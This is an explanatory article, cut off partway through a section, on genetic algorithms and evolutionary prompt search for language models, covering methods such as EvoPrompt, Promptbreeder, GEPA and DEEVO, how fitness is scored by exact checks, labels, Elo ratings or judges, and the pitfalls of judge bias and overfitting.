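# Genetic algorithms and adversarial search over language-model outputs: what selecting prompts and strategies can and cannot achieve

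## The basic loop of scoring, keeping and varying text

A genetic algorithm is a search method modeled on biological evolution. It keeps a set of possible solutions to a problem, scores each one, builds new solutions by altering and combining those that scored well, and repeats the process. For most of the method's history, the solutions were strings of ones and zeros or computer programs. If a language model writes the alterations, the same procedure can run on ordinary prose, including speeches, plans for playing a game and the instructions people give to models. Debate is a hard case because a debater faces an opponent who answers back, and because there is no exact measure of who won, as there is of whether a program has sorted a list of numbers.

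### What can evolve

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to give a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes by randomly drawing one piece after another according to those probabilities, so the same input, called a prompt, can produce different outputs. A prompt might be a question or an instruction such as "Argue for a sugar tax in 200 words."

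A candidate is any item that the search can keep or discard. The simplest kind is a finished text, such as a speech for a sugar tax, and improving it improves only that speech. A candidate can also be an instruction, which the model turns into a new speech on every run, on whatever topic the user supplies. The quality of an instruction is therefore an average over many speeches. A third kind of candidate is a strategy, which covers a whole exchange. It might tell the model to concede a minor point in the opening and return to it only if the opponent uses it, so the texts a strategy produces depend partly on the opponent.

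### One generation, step by step

Four two-sentence debate prompts can serve as a small population. The table gives invented scores for each prompt after a model used it in 20 debates. A judge, meaning a language model or a person who scores texts or picks winners, chose the winner of each debate.

| Prompt | Text | Wins out of 20 | Chance of selection per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open with your strongest statistic. Answer every objection. | 12 | 30% |
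| B | Tell one concrete story. End by restating your claim. | 9 | 22.5% |
| C | Concede one weak point early. Answer the opponent's best argument. | 14 | 35% |
| D | Use formal language. List as many reasons as you can. | 5 | 12.5% |

A candidate's fitness, which the search uses to rank it, is its number of wins. The search then selects parents. In the simple algorithm that Mitchell (1995) describes in *Genetic Algorithms*, a candidate's chance of being selected rises with its fitness, and the same candidate can be selected more than once. If the chance is proportional to wins, C fills an average of 1.4 of the four parent places and D fills 0.5. Suppose the draws pair A with C and then C with B, leaving D with no offspring.

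Crossover cuts two parents at the same point and swaps the parts after the cut. Cutting the bit strings 10000100 and 11111111 after the third digit gives 10011111 and 11100100. Cutting A and C after the first sentence gives "Open with your strongest statistic. Answer the opponent's best argument." and "Concede one weak point early. Answer every objection." The algorithm applies crossover only with a preset probability, and in this example it copies the other pair, C and B, unchanged. Mutation then makes small random changes. In Mitchell's version, each bit flips with a probability of perhaps 0.001. In this example, mutation changes B's "one concrete story" to "one short story".

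The generation ends with replacement, in which the four offspring take the place of the four parents. The judge then scores each offspring over 20 debates. The two crossed prompts win 15 and 10, the copy of C wins 11, and the altered B wins 10, which raises the average from 10 wins to 11.5. A classical run repeats these steps for 50 to 500 generations or more.

In *Genetic Algorithms*, a popular account of the method he invented, John Holland has the offspring replace only the low scorers, so that good parents survive. A search can also keep only the best candidate so far and replace it when a new one scores higher.

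The case for crossover rests on the idea that good solutions consist of good parts. Holland's Schema Theorem makes this precise for strings. Take a pattern *s*, such as "begins and ends with 1". Let *N(s,t)* be the number of strings in generation *t* that fit the pattern, *û(s,t)* their average fitness, and *F̄(t)* the average fitness of the whole population. If selection is proportional to fitness and nothing else happens, the expected number in the next generation is

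$$E[N(s,t+1)] = N(s,t)\,\frac{\hat{u}(s,t)}{\bar{F}(t)}$$

The sentence "Answer the opponent's best argument" occurs in one prompt, which won 14 debates when the average prompt won 10, so the expected number of copies in the next generation is 1.4. Selection makes patterns with above-average fitness more common and the others rarer. Crossover and mutation can break up a pattern, especially a long one, so the full schema theorem gives only a lower bound on the expected number of copies.

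It is less clear whether real runs succeed for this reason. Mitchell warned that the usual reading of the theorem makes assumptions that may not hold in practice, and *Adaptive Computation*, a later survey of Holland's legacy, still lists the question as the most controversial part of that legacy. Some early evidence for crossover comes from Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, who bred strategies for a simple repeated game. Runs with one parent per offspring were half as likely as runs with two to produce populations that clearly outdid the best human entry. With forty runs of each kind, though, that is a difference of five or six runs. Crossover between prompts has a further problem, because a sentence that helps in one prompt can conflict with its new neighbour in another, as when "Concede one weak point early" is followed by "Answer every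 objection."

### From bit strings to model-written changes

Alan Turing proposed an evolutionary search for machine intelligence in 1948, though without a population or recombination, as Koza (2010) recounts in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*. The first attempts, around 1960, relied on mutation and fared poorly. By the mid-1960s Holland had made recombination central, and he published the general theory in 1975. John Koza's 1992 book on genetic programming extended the method from strings to computer programs, and by 2010 he could list 76 results that met his criteria for competing with human work, including rediscoveries of patented electronic circuits. Throughout this period, researchers had to build special encodings in which random changes had a fair chance of making sense, because, as Holland had observed, mutating the text of a FORTRAN program would mostly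 yield "no program at all". In 2022 Lehman, Jain and colleagues instead used a language model to write the mutations, in *Evolution through Large Models*.

Lehman and colleagues used a model trained on recorded code changes, each with the programmer's short note describing it. Given a program and a note, the model proposes a plausible edit. To compare this with random mutation, they took a short program that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd, and planted up to five bugs in it: four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor. Each method had a single step to fix every bug. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 trials. The model did fix all five, and its success rate dropped only when the wrong divisor, a different kind of mistake, was added to the misnamed variables.

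This is good evidence that a model can make several coordinated changes at once, which random mutation almost never does. It is weaker evidence about speeches. Programmers often correct misnamed variables, so the model had probably learned from many similar repairs, and a unit test showed whether each of its own repairs worked. Lehman and colleagues said only that candidates in natural language were conceivable and that their usefulness would depend on the application.

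The new operators also take much more computation than classical ones. Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, note that classical mutation takes almost none, so classical algorithms could run millions of evaluations. With model calls, populations have often shrunk to dozens or low hundreds of candidates. Models can also do other jobs in the loop. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*, reviewed 152 papers and found models that write the starting population, adjust the search settings or do the scoring. In some systems, a model runs the whole search without a surrounding algorithm. These systems often do worse than classical algorithms and tend to scale badly as the number of numerical variables grows.

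### Best-of-N, the search without evolution

Brandenberger and colleagues classify the ways a model can produce a new candidate by how many existing candidates it uses: none for generation from scratch, one for mutation, and two or more for recombination. A search that uses only generation is best-of-N, which draws N independent outputs, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N is the natural baseline for any evolutionary method, provided that both get the same budget. Scoring the two generations of debate prompts above took 160 debates, which would also have been enough to test eight prompts generated from scratch.

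Brandenberger and colleagues prove how fresh sampling compares with mutation in a simple model. Each candidate is a number, the score reveals it exactly, and fresh draws follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. The expected best of *n* fresh draws grows like √(2 log *n*), so squaring the number of draws multiplies it by only about 1.4. If the average child keeps only a fixed fraction, below one, of its parent's value, adding mutation helps by at most a constant factor. If the child keeps all of that value, with some random variation, the best value grows in proportion to the number of calls. If the child improves on its parent by a fixed percentage, growth is exponential. These rates will not carry over to debate speeches, which cannot improve without limit and whose quality no judge can measure exactly. But the results show that evolution's advantage depends on how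 much of a good prompt's quality survives a rewrite.

### Looking ahead to the opponent's reply

A genetic algorithm judges a candidate by the results of whole debates, while game-tree search chooses the next move within a single debate. The tree starts from the current position, with a branch for every available move, then a branch for every reply to each move, and so on until the game ends or the search stops and estimates who is ahead.

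Suppose a debater arguing for the sugar tax can open with figures on health costs or with an appeal to fairness, and the opponent has two possible replies. The table gives made-up probabilities that the judge will pick the debater.

| Opening | Opponent disputes the evidence | Opponent appeals to personal freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Cost figures | 30% | 90% |
| Fairness | 60% | 50% |

Minimax means choosing the move whose worst outcome, after the opponent's best reply, is least bad. The calculation runs backwards from the end. Against the cost figures a capable opponent disputes the evidence and leaves the debater with 30%. Against the appeal to fairness the better reply is personal freedom, which leaves 50%. Minimax therefore opens with fairness:

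$$\max\{\min(30,90),\ \min(60,50)\} = 50$$

Averaging over the two replies would instead favour the cost figures, at 60% against 55%. That would be the right choice against an opponent who picks replies at random. The right opening therefore depends on the expected opponent, and a search that scores its candidates only against weak opponents will come to favour openings that a strong one can exploit.

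Game trees also grow quickly with the number of moves. Holland estimated that chess has about 10⁶⁰ possibilities, assuming ten alternatives per move and thirty moves a side. A debate has far more alternatives at each turn, since a debater could give any possible speech.

### Where the score can mislead

The selection set is the group of topics, questions or opponents on which the search scores its candidates. Researchers keep a separate held-out set, which the search never uses, for the final test. They need one because a prompt may win only because it happens to suit, say, the twenty topics in the selection set. Scoring it on those topics again would repeat the good result, and only new topics would reveal this. A held-out set loses its value once researchers adjust the search after seeing the results, because it is then helping to select candidates.

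Even on suitable topics, a score contains error. In the worked example, prompt C won 14 debates in the first generation, and an exact copy of it won 11 in the second. This is random error, which differs from one measurement to the next. It arises because the model chooses its words partly by chance and the judge may be inconsistent. A prompt with a true win rate of 60% wins 12 debates out of 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so scores of 14 and then 11 are unsurprising. Running 80 debates instead of 20 halves the standard deviation of the measured win rate, from 11 percentage points to 5.5.

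Systematic error always favours the same feature. If a judge prefers longer speeches, for example, the longer of two equally good speeches might win 58% of the time. Running two thousand debates would measure that 58% more precisely without moving it towards 50%, and a search that selected by the judge's verdicts would produce longer speeches. Held-out topics do not help if the same judge scores them. To find the error, researchers need another measure of quality, such as a fact check or a different judge, though a different judge may share the same preference.

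### Three claims about an evolved prompt

If an evolved debate prompt ends its run with more wins than its ancestors, the result could support three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The weakest claim is that the score rose. This is almost guaranteed because the search keeps whatever scores highest, and it applies only to the selection set and the judge in use. The second claim is that the text is better, which requires ruling out luck and the judge's biases as explanations for the extra wins. The third is that the gain holds against opponents or on topics not used in the search. This needs a held-out set, because a prompt that meets the second requirement can still fail in those new conditions.

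Axelrod's experiment shows how much these can differ even when the scoring is perfect. The game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Mutual cooperation pays three points each and mutual defection one each, while a lone defector gets five and the victim nothing. A strategy was a string of 70 letters that fixed a move for every possible history of the last three rounds, plus assumptions to start from. Its fitness was its average payoff against eight fixed opponents from an earlier tournament of human-written programs. The best program in that tournament was TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Most of Axelrod's forty runs rediscovered something like it. In eleven runs the typical strategy did substantially better. It defected on the first move, used the response to work out which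 opponent it faced, and exploited the one it could.

A computer calculated the scores from the payoffs, so the new strategies could not have gained by fooling a judge, and they did outperform TIT FOR TAT against those eight opponents. Axelrod still declined to call them better than TIT FOR TAT, and expected them to be "probably not very robust in other environments". He had chosen the eight carefully, and a program's results against them accounted for 98% of the variance in tournament scores. But that figure described programs that people had written for a general contest, and it might not hold for strategies bred to beat those eight in particular.

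## How a language model mutates, recombines and keeps prompts

Lehman and colleagues had used a language model to mutate programs. In September 2023, two systems, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, applied the same idea to prompts. They replaced the classical operators with written requests to a model.

### Requests that replace crossover and mutation

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) carries out crossover and mutation through a two-step request to a language model. The model receives two parent prompts, combines them into one, and then alters the result. Given prompts A and C from the debate example, it might write "Open with your strongest statistic, concede one weak point, and answer the opponent's best argument." Unlike a program that cuts and splices text, the model can drop one of two conflicting instructions. The rest of the algorithm is conventional. The program selects parents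 with probability proportional to their scores, produces as many children as there are prompts in the population, and keeps the better half of the combined old and new prompts.

A variant of EvoPrompt borrows from differential evolution, a method for optimising lists of numbers. That method takes the difference between two candidates *b* and *c*, scales it by a factor *F*, and adds it to a third candidate *a*:

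$$y = a + F(b-c)$$

Guo and colleagues used a language model to approximate subtracting one prompt from another, since text can't be subtracted directly. The model finds where two randomly chosen prompts differ, rewrites only those parts, and works them into the best prompt so far. It then combines the result with another prompt to produce a child, which replaces that prompt if the child scores higher. They reasoned that wording shared by two surviving prompts probably helps and should stay. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, rewriting only the differences gave 75.6% accuracy, against 69.9% when the model could rewrite everything. On a text-simplification task, the same restriction raised the score by only half a point.

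GPT-3.5 wrote the new prompts in these experiments. When a small model, Alpaca-7B, followed the prompts on seven classification datasets, the human-written ones averaged 71.1% and those from the two versions of EvoPrompt averaged 76.3% and 77.1%. More than half of the larger gain came from the subjectivity task, where the human-written prompt did no better than chance. Guo and colleagues also ran each version once with GPT-3.5 on 22 harder reasoning tasks, where the two versions beat the stock phrase "Let's think step by step" by an average of 2.5 and 3.5 points.

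The method of choosing parents mattered little. Choosing them in proportion to their scores gave an average of 48.2 on two tasks, and choosing them at random gave 47.5. This is probably partly because good prompts have similar scores. If scores range from 45 to 50, the best prompt is only 11% more likely to become a parent than the worst. Most of the selection pressure comes from discarding the lower half in every round.

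### Evolving the instructions for change

The request for a new version is itself a prompt, so it can evolve too. In the system that Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) describe in *Promptbreeder*, each member of the population holds two task prompts, which the model follows one after the other, and a mutation prompt such as "Make a variant of the prompt." Write *P* for a task prompt, *M* for its mutation prompt and *H* for a fixed instruction to summarise and improve whatever follows. Joining two texts and giving them to the model produces a new version of either:

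$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

The program immediately applies a new mutation prompt to the task prompt. A mutation prompt therefore has no score of its own and survives if the task prompts it produces score well.

The population has 50 members and typically evolves for 20 to 30 generations. The program pairs members at random, scores both on 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. It mutates each copy with one of nine operators. Some write a task prompt from scratch or reword an existing one. Others have the model continue a list of the current population, or a list of the best past prompts in order of quality. Two operators change the mutation prompt, and another uses a correct solution to infer an instruction that could have led to it. Crossover has a 10% chance of replacing a task prompt with a whole task prompt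 from another member.

Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, using Google's PaLM 2-L model. A rival method with one fixed mutation prompt had reached 80.2%. The winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". When Fernando and colleagues removed the self-referential parts one at a time, scores fell in nearly all cases. The largest benefit came from rewording the task description to create the first population, before any evolution. The researchers suggested evolving prompts for models that compete with each other in dialogue, which is close to debate, but did not try it.

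### Diagnosing failures before rewriting

EvoPrompt gives the model the text of the parents and no information about where they went wrong. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, adds that information. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, divide the training questions into a feedback set, from which the model learns, and a validation set, which serves as the selection set. Each round then has five steps:

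1. The program picks a parent and runs it on a small random batch of feedback questions, recording a trace of the model's reasoning, its use of tools and its answers.
2. A scoring function returns a number for each answer and, where possible, an explanation, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that the system failed to find.
3. A model reads the prompt, traces, scores and explanations, works out which instructions led to the failures, and writes a new prompt.
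4. The program runs the new prompt on the same small batch and discards it unless it beats its parent.
5. A prompt that passes goes through the whole validation set and joins the pool. Its parent stays in the pool as well.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average, which luck tends to inflate. The small batch in step four saves money because full validation takes up most of the budget.

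In a debate, the trace would be the transcript and the explanation would be the judge's reasons. If the judge wrote that the speaker had ignored a tax's effect on poor households, the model might add "Say who bears the cost before the opponent does" to the prompt. An unhelpful or mistaken reason would lead to an equally specific rule, and a small batch of debates scored by the same judge might not reveal the mistake.

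### Keeping prompts that lead on some task

GEPA chooses parent prompts in a way meant to stop one early success from dominating the search. The table gives invented results for three debate prompts, each used in ten debates on three topics.

| Prompt | Sugar tax | School uniforms | Nuclear power | Average wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | **8** | **8** | 3 | 6.3 |
| F | 3 | 4 | **9** | 5.3 |
| G | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5.3 |

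A search that always improved the best overall prompt would work only on E. GEPA instead finds the best prompt for each topic. E is best on two topics and F on one, so GEPA picks E as the next parent with probability 2/3 and F with probability 1/3. F is worth keeping because it may contain an instruction about technical subjects that E lacks. G has the same average as F but isn't the best on any topic, so GEPA doesn't pick it.

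"Pareto" refers to dominance. One prompt dominates another if it does at least as well on every topic and better on at least one, as E does compared with G. GEPA also removes a prompt that ties for the lead on a topic if another prompt dominates it. If G had won 8 debates on the sugar tax, it would have tied with E there, but GEPA would have removed it because E would still have dominated it.

Under this rule, a prompt that won seven debates on every topic would never become a parent, because it would lead on no topic, even though it would have the best average. GEPA could still return it at the end, because the final choice is based on the average.

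Agrawal and colleagues compared three selection rules on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Always rewriting the best prompt raised the average score by 6.1 points over the starting prompts, keeping the top four raised it by 5.1, and Pareto selection raised it by 12.4. In one search tree they show, the version that always rewrote the best prompt found an improvement at once, then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine it.

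### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and MIPROv2, a prompt optimiser that selects instructions and worked examples together. The six tasks were answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA), checking claims against Wikipedia (HoVer), following exact formatting rules (IFBench), using an outside model without leaking personal data (PUPA), and solving two sets of maths problems. The table gives average scores on held-out questions.

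| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | – |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO made 24,000 runs of the system on each task. GEPA's budgets were between 1,839 and 7,051 runs, or 3 to 13 times fewer. The widely quoted figure of 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. That figure leaves out the runs GEPA made afterward in the same search.

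GEPA's lead over GRPO varies greatly between tasks. It was 19.0 points on HotpotQA and 13.7 on HoVer, which together account for more than nine-tenths of its total lead across tasks. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, GRPO won by 6 points. The feedback in HotpotQA and HoVer lists the documents that the system should have retrieved, which is nearly as informative as feedback can be. The starting prompts were also bare. In HotpotQA, the prompt for writing a second search query listed only the input fields and the output field. GEPA expanded it into detailed advice on finding missing information, and part of the gain may reflect how little the original contained.

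Later results are less favourable. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, compared a prompt-evolution algorithm similar to GEPA with reinforcement learning on larger models. Evolution scored about one point higher on two mathematics tests and about one point lower on a third. On a task that required repeated use of a search engine, it scored 34.0%, compared with 44.2% for reinforcement learning. Their own method, E-SPL, evolves the system prompt while training the weights. It beat either approach alone on all four tasks. On the 2025 AIME, for example, it scored 60.6%, compared with 57.3% for evolution and 56.3% for reinforcement learning. Most of these figures come from single runs.

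In *Beneath the Surface* (November 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested GEPA and three other methods on agents built around GPT-5.4. An agent is a model together with the prompts, tools and code that let it carry out a task. They used 97 banking tasks and 89 command-line tasks, with two agent designs for each set, and ran every agent eight times. GEPA changed the success rate by +0.8, −0.8, +2.7 and −1.8 points in the four settings. None of these changes could be distinguished from the variation between repeated runs, and GEPA's search was the most expensive of the four in every setting. Two methods that focus more on engineering the agent than on distilling feedback into advice gained between 1.8 and 6.6 points in all four settings.

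A capable model with a well-developed starting prompt may have less to gain from better instructions. Results for *ReflectivePrompt* (Zhuravlev, Khairullin and colleagues, 2025), another method in which the model reflects before rewriting, are consistent with this. The model writes hints before each crossover and mutation, some based on the current parents and some accumulated over the whole run. On classification tasks from a hard reasoning benchmark, this beat the best earlier evolutionary method by 6.6% with a weaker model and by 1.0% with a stronger one.

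### One elite for each type of behaviour

Pareto selection preserves variety by keeping prompts that do well on different tasks, while quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type. The standard quality-diversity method is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer chooses a few features that describe behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. Each cell holds at most one candidate, its elite. The program repeatedly picks an elite at random, mutates it, scores the child and finds the child's cell. If the cell is empty, the child fills it. If the cell is occupied, the child replaces the elite only if it scores higher.

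The grid below sorts debate prompts by how they open and whether they concede anything. The numbers are invented wins out of 20.

| | Concedes a point | Concedes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a statistic | 11 | 14 |
| Opens with a story | 6 | 9 |

Suppose a new prompt opens with a statistic, concedes nothing and wins 12. The program discards it because the elite in its cell won 14, even though it outscores the other three elites. The program keeps a new prompt that tells a story, concedes a point and wins 7, because the elite in that cell won only 6.

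Keeping the weak prompt can help if it is a stepping stone, meaning a candidate only a few changes away from a much better one. A prompt that combines a story with a concession might lose most debates until a rewrite makes the concession part of the story. A search that keeps only high scorers would have deleted the prompt before that rewrite. But the grid's usefulness depends on the designer's choice of features, every additional feature multiplies the number of cells to fill, and for prose a model or a person usually has to judge which cell a text belongs in.

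Wang and colleagues tested how well a candidate's score predicts its value as a parent. For each of their four combinations of tasks and agent design, they took the final agents from the four methods and produced three children from each by the same procedure. The highest-scoring agent's children never showed the largest average improvement. The selection rules from three of the methods, including GEPA, picked the best parent 9% and 18% of the time on the banking tasks, compared with 25% for random choice, and 56% and 60% of the time on the command-line tasks. The test somewhat favours weak parents because it measures improvement over the parent's own score, and a low scorer has more room to rise. It is therefore better evidence of which agents are easiest to improve than of which will have the best descendants.

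Strict entry rules can also remove good candidates. Wang and colleagues replayed the searches with a rule that admitted a new agent only if it raised the average and did little damage on individual tasks. The best candidate survived in six of sixteen pools, compared with fifteen under the original rules. This comparison favors the original rules, because they often kept many more agents and a larger pool is more likely to include the best one.

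### What crossover adds

A varied pool is valuable for crossover because two parents can only complement each other if they contain different things. Brandenberger and colleagues prove that variety can be indispensable, using a puzzle in which the search must recover a hidden string of *n* bits. Each candidate is an equation about the string, such as "bits 2 and 5 add up to an odd number". Generation draws a random equation, and recombination adds two equations together to make a third. If the search can store *w* equations at a time, the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to

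$$w + 2^{\,n-w}$$

For a 30-bit string, storing 30 equations makes this quantity 31, while storing only 15 makes it about 33,000. No choice of steps avoids this penalty. Another construction shows that generation, mutation and recombination can all be necessary at once, so that a search with too few of any one of them does not reach a nearly optimal result.

These proofs establish that such problems exist, but prompts may not be among them. Adding two true equations always gives another true equation, whereas two good pieces of advice can interfere with each other. Wang and colleagues took eight evolved agents and separately tested two groups of changes from each. In six cases, the complete agent was more reliable than the original with either group alone. In one of those six, each group alone made the original slightly worse, while the full set improved it by 2.7 points. In the other two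 cases, one group did better without the other.

Crossover shows no consistent benefit in direct comparisons of search with and without it. GEPA has an optional crossover called Merge, for systems that use several prompts in sequence. Merge looks for two candidates that share an ancestor but have improvements in different prompts, and builds a new system from the improved version of each prompt. It raised the average score from 65.2 to 66.4 on GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 on Qwen3 8B, largely because the IFBench score fell from 38.6 to 28.2. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to timing. They used the same settings for both models and think Merge should wait until the candidates have diverged enough, but they did not test this.

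E-SPL gives the model more information for crossover by showing it which standing instructions did best on which problems. The model judges whether a particular rule explains each win, then adds the useful rules to the best set overall. Even so, mutation alone scored 45.1% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 44.5% for mutation with crossover. On another test, the scores were 51.6% and 52.7%. Zhang and colleagues call the two versions comparable, and differences this small in single runs give no reason to prefer either.

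Crossover seems most promising where a system has separate parts that can improve independently. A debate system with separate prompts for the opening, rebuttal and closing would suit it better than a single prompt whose sentences all affect the same speech. Even there, a new opening can undermine a rebuttal written to follow the old one.

### Copies, long prompts and false lessons

A model asked for something new often repeats part of its input. Fernando and colleagues found that when they included scores in the list of current prompts, the model ignored their meaning and copied entries. They removed the scores and left out any prompt whose measured textual similarity to another on the list exceeded 0.95. In a version that ordered the list from worst to best, the model imitated the last entry too closely, so they told it, falsely, that the list ran from best to worst. This appeared to make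 the results more varied. Later systems give the model scores along with traces that explain them.

A search can stall when new prompts are too similar to old ones. Automatic Prompt Engineer, an earlier system that samples prompts and rewords the best, gained little after three rounds, and its designers dropped the repeated rounds. Lack of variety may be less of a problem with newer models. Zhang and colleagues started E-SPL from a single set of instructions and report that near-identical prompts were not usually the bottleneck, because the model kept drawing new lessons from new mistakes.

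Prompts also tend to grow, because the model adds rules in response to failures and a score based on accuracy alone doesn't reward deleting them. GEPA encourages this by asking the model for every specialised fact that might help later. Its prompts were still up to nine times shorter than those from MIPROv2, which include worked examples. *MOPrompt* (Câmara, Luz and colleagues, 2025) made brevity a second objective and kept prompts that no other prompt beat on both length and accuracy. On Portuguese film reviews, its best prompt had 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) and matched the 97% accuracy of a 16-token prompt from an EvoPrompt-style search. Both searches used the same 100 reviews to select prompts and to measure the reported accuracy, and cutting five tokens from a short sentence is much easier than shortening a page of rules. E-SPL limits growth directly by allowing the model at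 most two edits per problem, requiring it to merge overlapping rules, and asking it to keep each rule to 32 words.

A prompt can score well and still have little to do with the task. Zhuravlev and colleagues saw large models do fairly well with partly or wholly irrelevant instructions, presumably because the questions themselves made the task clear. Selecting by score doesn't penalize irrelevance, so a prompt's wording can drift away from its original purpose over several generations. Zhuravlev and colleagues reduced the problem by including a short task description in every request for a crossover or mutation.

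A model that diagnoses a failure can also draw the wrong lesson from it. According to Zhang and colleagues, this held E-SPL back more often than a lack of variety. Some of its evolved rules for mathematics were true only in special cases, although they still helped on average. A person can read and correct such a rule much more easily than a change to the model's weights. But an average can hide the harm that a rewrite does. All sixteen evolved agents that Wang and colleagues tested gained some tasks and lost others. One became 5.2 points more reliable on the banking tasks overall, yet failed all eight attempts at each of ten tasks that the original agent had solved at least once.

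## What can serve as the fitness score

Every search described so far ranks its candidates by a score. The score usually comes from an exact check, accuracy on labelled questions, wins in contests between two candidates, or a judge's rating against a rubric (a written list of what to look for). These are listed roughly from most to least trustworthy, although a well-tested rubric can be more reliable than a badly run contest.

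### Exact checks and labelled questions

An exact check is a calculation that leaves no room for opinion, such as testing whether a program sorts a list or counting the points a strategy scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone has to write the check once, and after that each score takes only the computing time needed to run the candidate. Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, compare exact and estimated scoring on a simulated task in which a program pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The score is the share of the target that the block covers. Five searches with exact scoring reached an average of 77%, compared with 62% for five searches in which a language model estimated the score from a rubric. Every exact search kept the best program it had found, so raising the 77% average would have required writing better programs rather than scoring them better at the end.

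An exact check misses any quality its designer didn't include. A computer can count the words in a debate speech and confirm that each quotation appears in its source, but a speech can pass both checks and still be unpersuasive.

Accuracy on labelled questions can also be calculated, but people must first supply the right answers, and the model must then answer many questions for each candidate. EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder and GEPA mostly used this kind of score. It measures how often a prompt leads to the labelled answer, so it misses errors in the labels and any quality other than correctness, including whether the reasoning was sound. Many tasks have no answer key. When people compare two answers to an open-ended request, they often disagree about which is better, and *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an agreement rate of only 65.7% on one widely used test. Most debate topics are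 also open-ended, although a debate about a factual question does have a right answer.

### Wins and Elo ratings

Without an answer key, judging which of two speeches is better is often easier than scoring either one. A candidate's fitness can then be its share of wins, as in the example of the four debate prompts. But that share depends on the opposition, and a candidate that wins seven times out of ten against strong opponents may be better than one that wins nine out of ten against weak ones.

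The Elo rating, which comes from chess, takes the opponent's strength into account. Each candidate has a rating *R*, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often A will beat B:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A leads by 132 points, the exponent is −132/400, or −0.33. Ten to that power is about 0.47, so *E* is 1/1.47, or about 68%. After each contest, A's rating moves in proportion to how surprising the result was:

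$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E)$$

Here *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how much ratings change. If *K* is 32, a favourite with a 132-point lead gains 10 points by winning and drops 22 by losing. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave them unchanged. A prompt that climbs from 1,000 to 1,132 should beat a prompt at its old rating 68% of the time, and so should one that climbs from 2,000 to 2,132, even though the first gain is 13.2% and the second is 6.6%. A percentage rise in Elo therefore doesn't measure improvement. Ratings from two separate searches also can't be compared unless some candidates from one have played candidates from the other.

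The number of contests grows faster than the population. Pairing every prompt with every other takes 45 pairings for ten prompts and 190 for twenty, and each pairing needs several contests. The resulting rating measures a prompt's strength only relative to that group and according to that judge, so the best of ten poor prompts will still have a high rating.

### Debates that decide which prompt survives

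*Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings as the fitness for tasks that have no numerical score. Its system, DEEVO, starts with ten prompts rated 1,000 and runs for five generations. In each generation, it pairs the prompts at random and runs both on the same input. A model then generates a three-round debate about which output is better, and a final call picks the winner. Another call uses the debate to write a child prompt that draws more on the winner than on the loser, and 40% of the children are also mutated. DEEVO reserves some places in the next generation for children and gives the rest to the highest-rated prompts. Without the reserved places, a child rated 1,000 would rank below any older prompt that had won its only debate.

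In the main experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the prompts, argued both sides, chose the winners and wrote the child prompts. Nair and colleagues used labels only for the final test on two tasks. On customer-service conversations, DEEVO's prompts reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the best rival method, SPO, which also searches without labels, and 68.5% for the model without an optimised prompt. On a task about following directions, DEEVO and SPO both reached about 97%. Because accuracy was measured against labels, a judge's bias cannot explain the gain on customer service. Promptbreeder scored only 49.1% on the same conversations, so a search can produce poor prompts even with a more trustworthy kind of score.

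The debates seem to improve accuracy, which fell to 74.1% on customer service when a single verdict replaced them. They also account for much of the computation, which grows with the number of prompts, rounds and generations.

The evidence is weaker for writing, role-play and humanities questions, the open-ended tasks where the system is most needed. DEEVO's outputs beat SPO's in 67% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the category and the model, but a model judge chose those winners too.

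The rising Elo ratings that Nair and colleagues also present as a sign of better prompts would occur even if a coin flip decided every debate. Each winner takes points from a loser and the search then discards low-rated prompts, which pushes the survivors' average above 1,000. The top rating is also unreliable, because a prompt has one debate per generation and so at most five in total. Ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (about 0.15), although correlations with individual right or wrong answers tend to be low even for a good predictor.

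### Ratings against a rubric

A judge can rate one candidate at a time, so twenty candidates need twenty ratings instead of the 190 comparisons needed to pair each one with every other. The judge can also be a cheap model. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges, and in April 2026 they cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens. At those prices, reading 160 debates of 2,000 tokens each would cost between 5 cents and $1.60.

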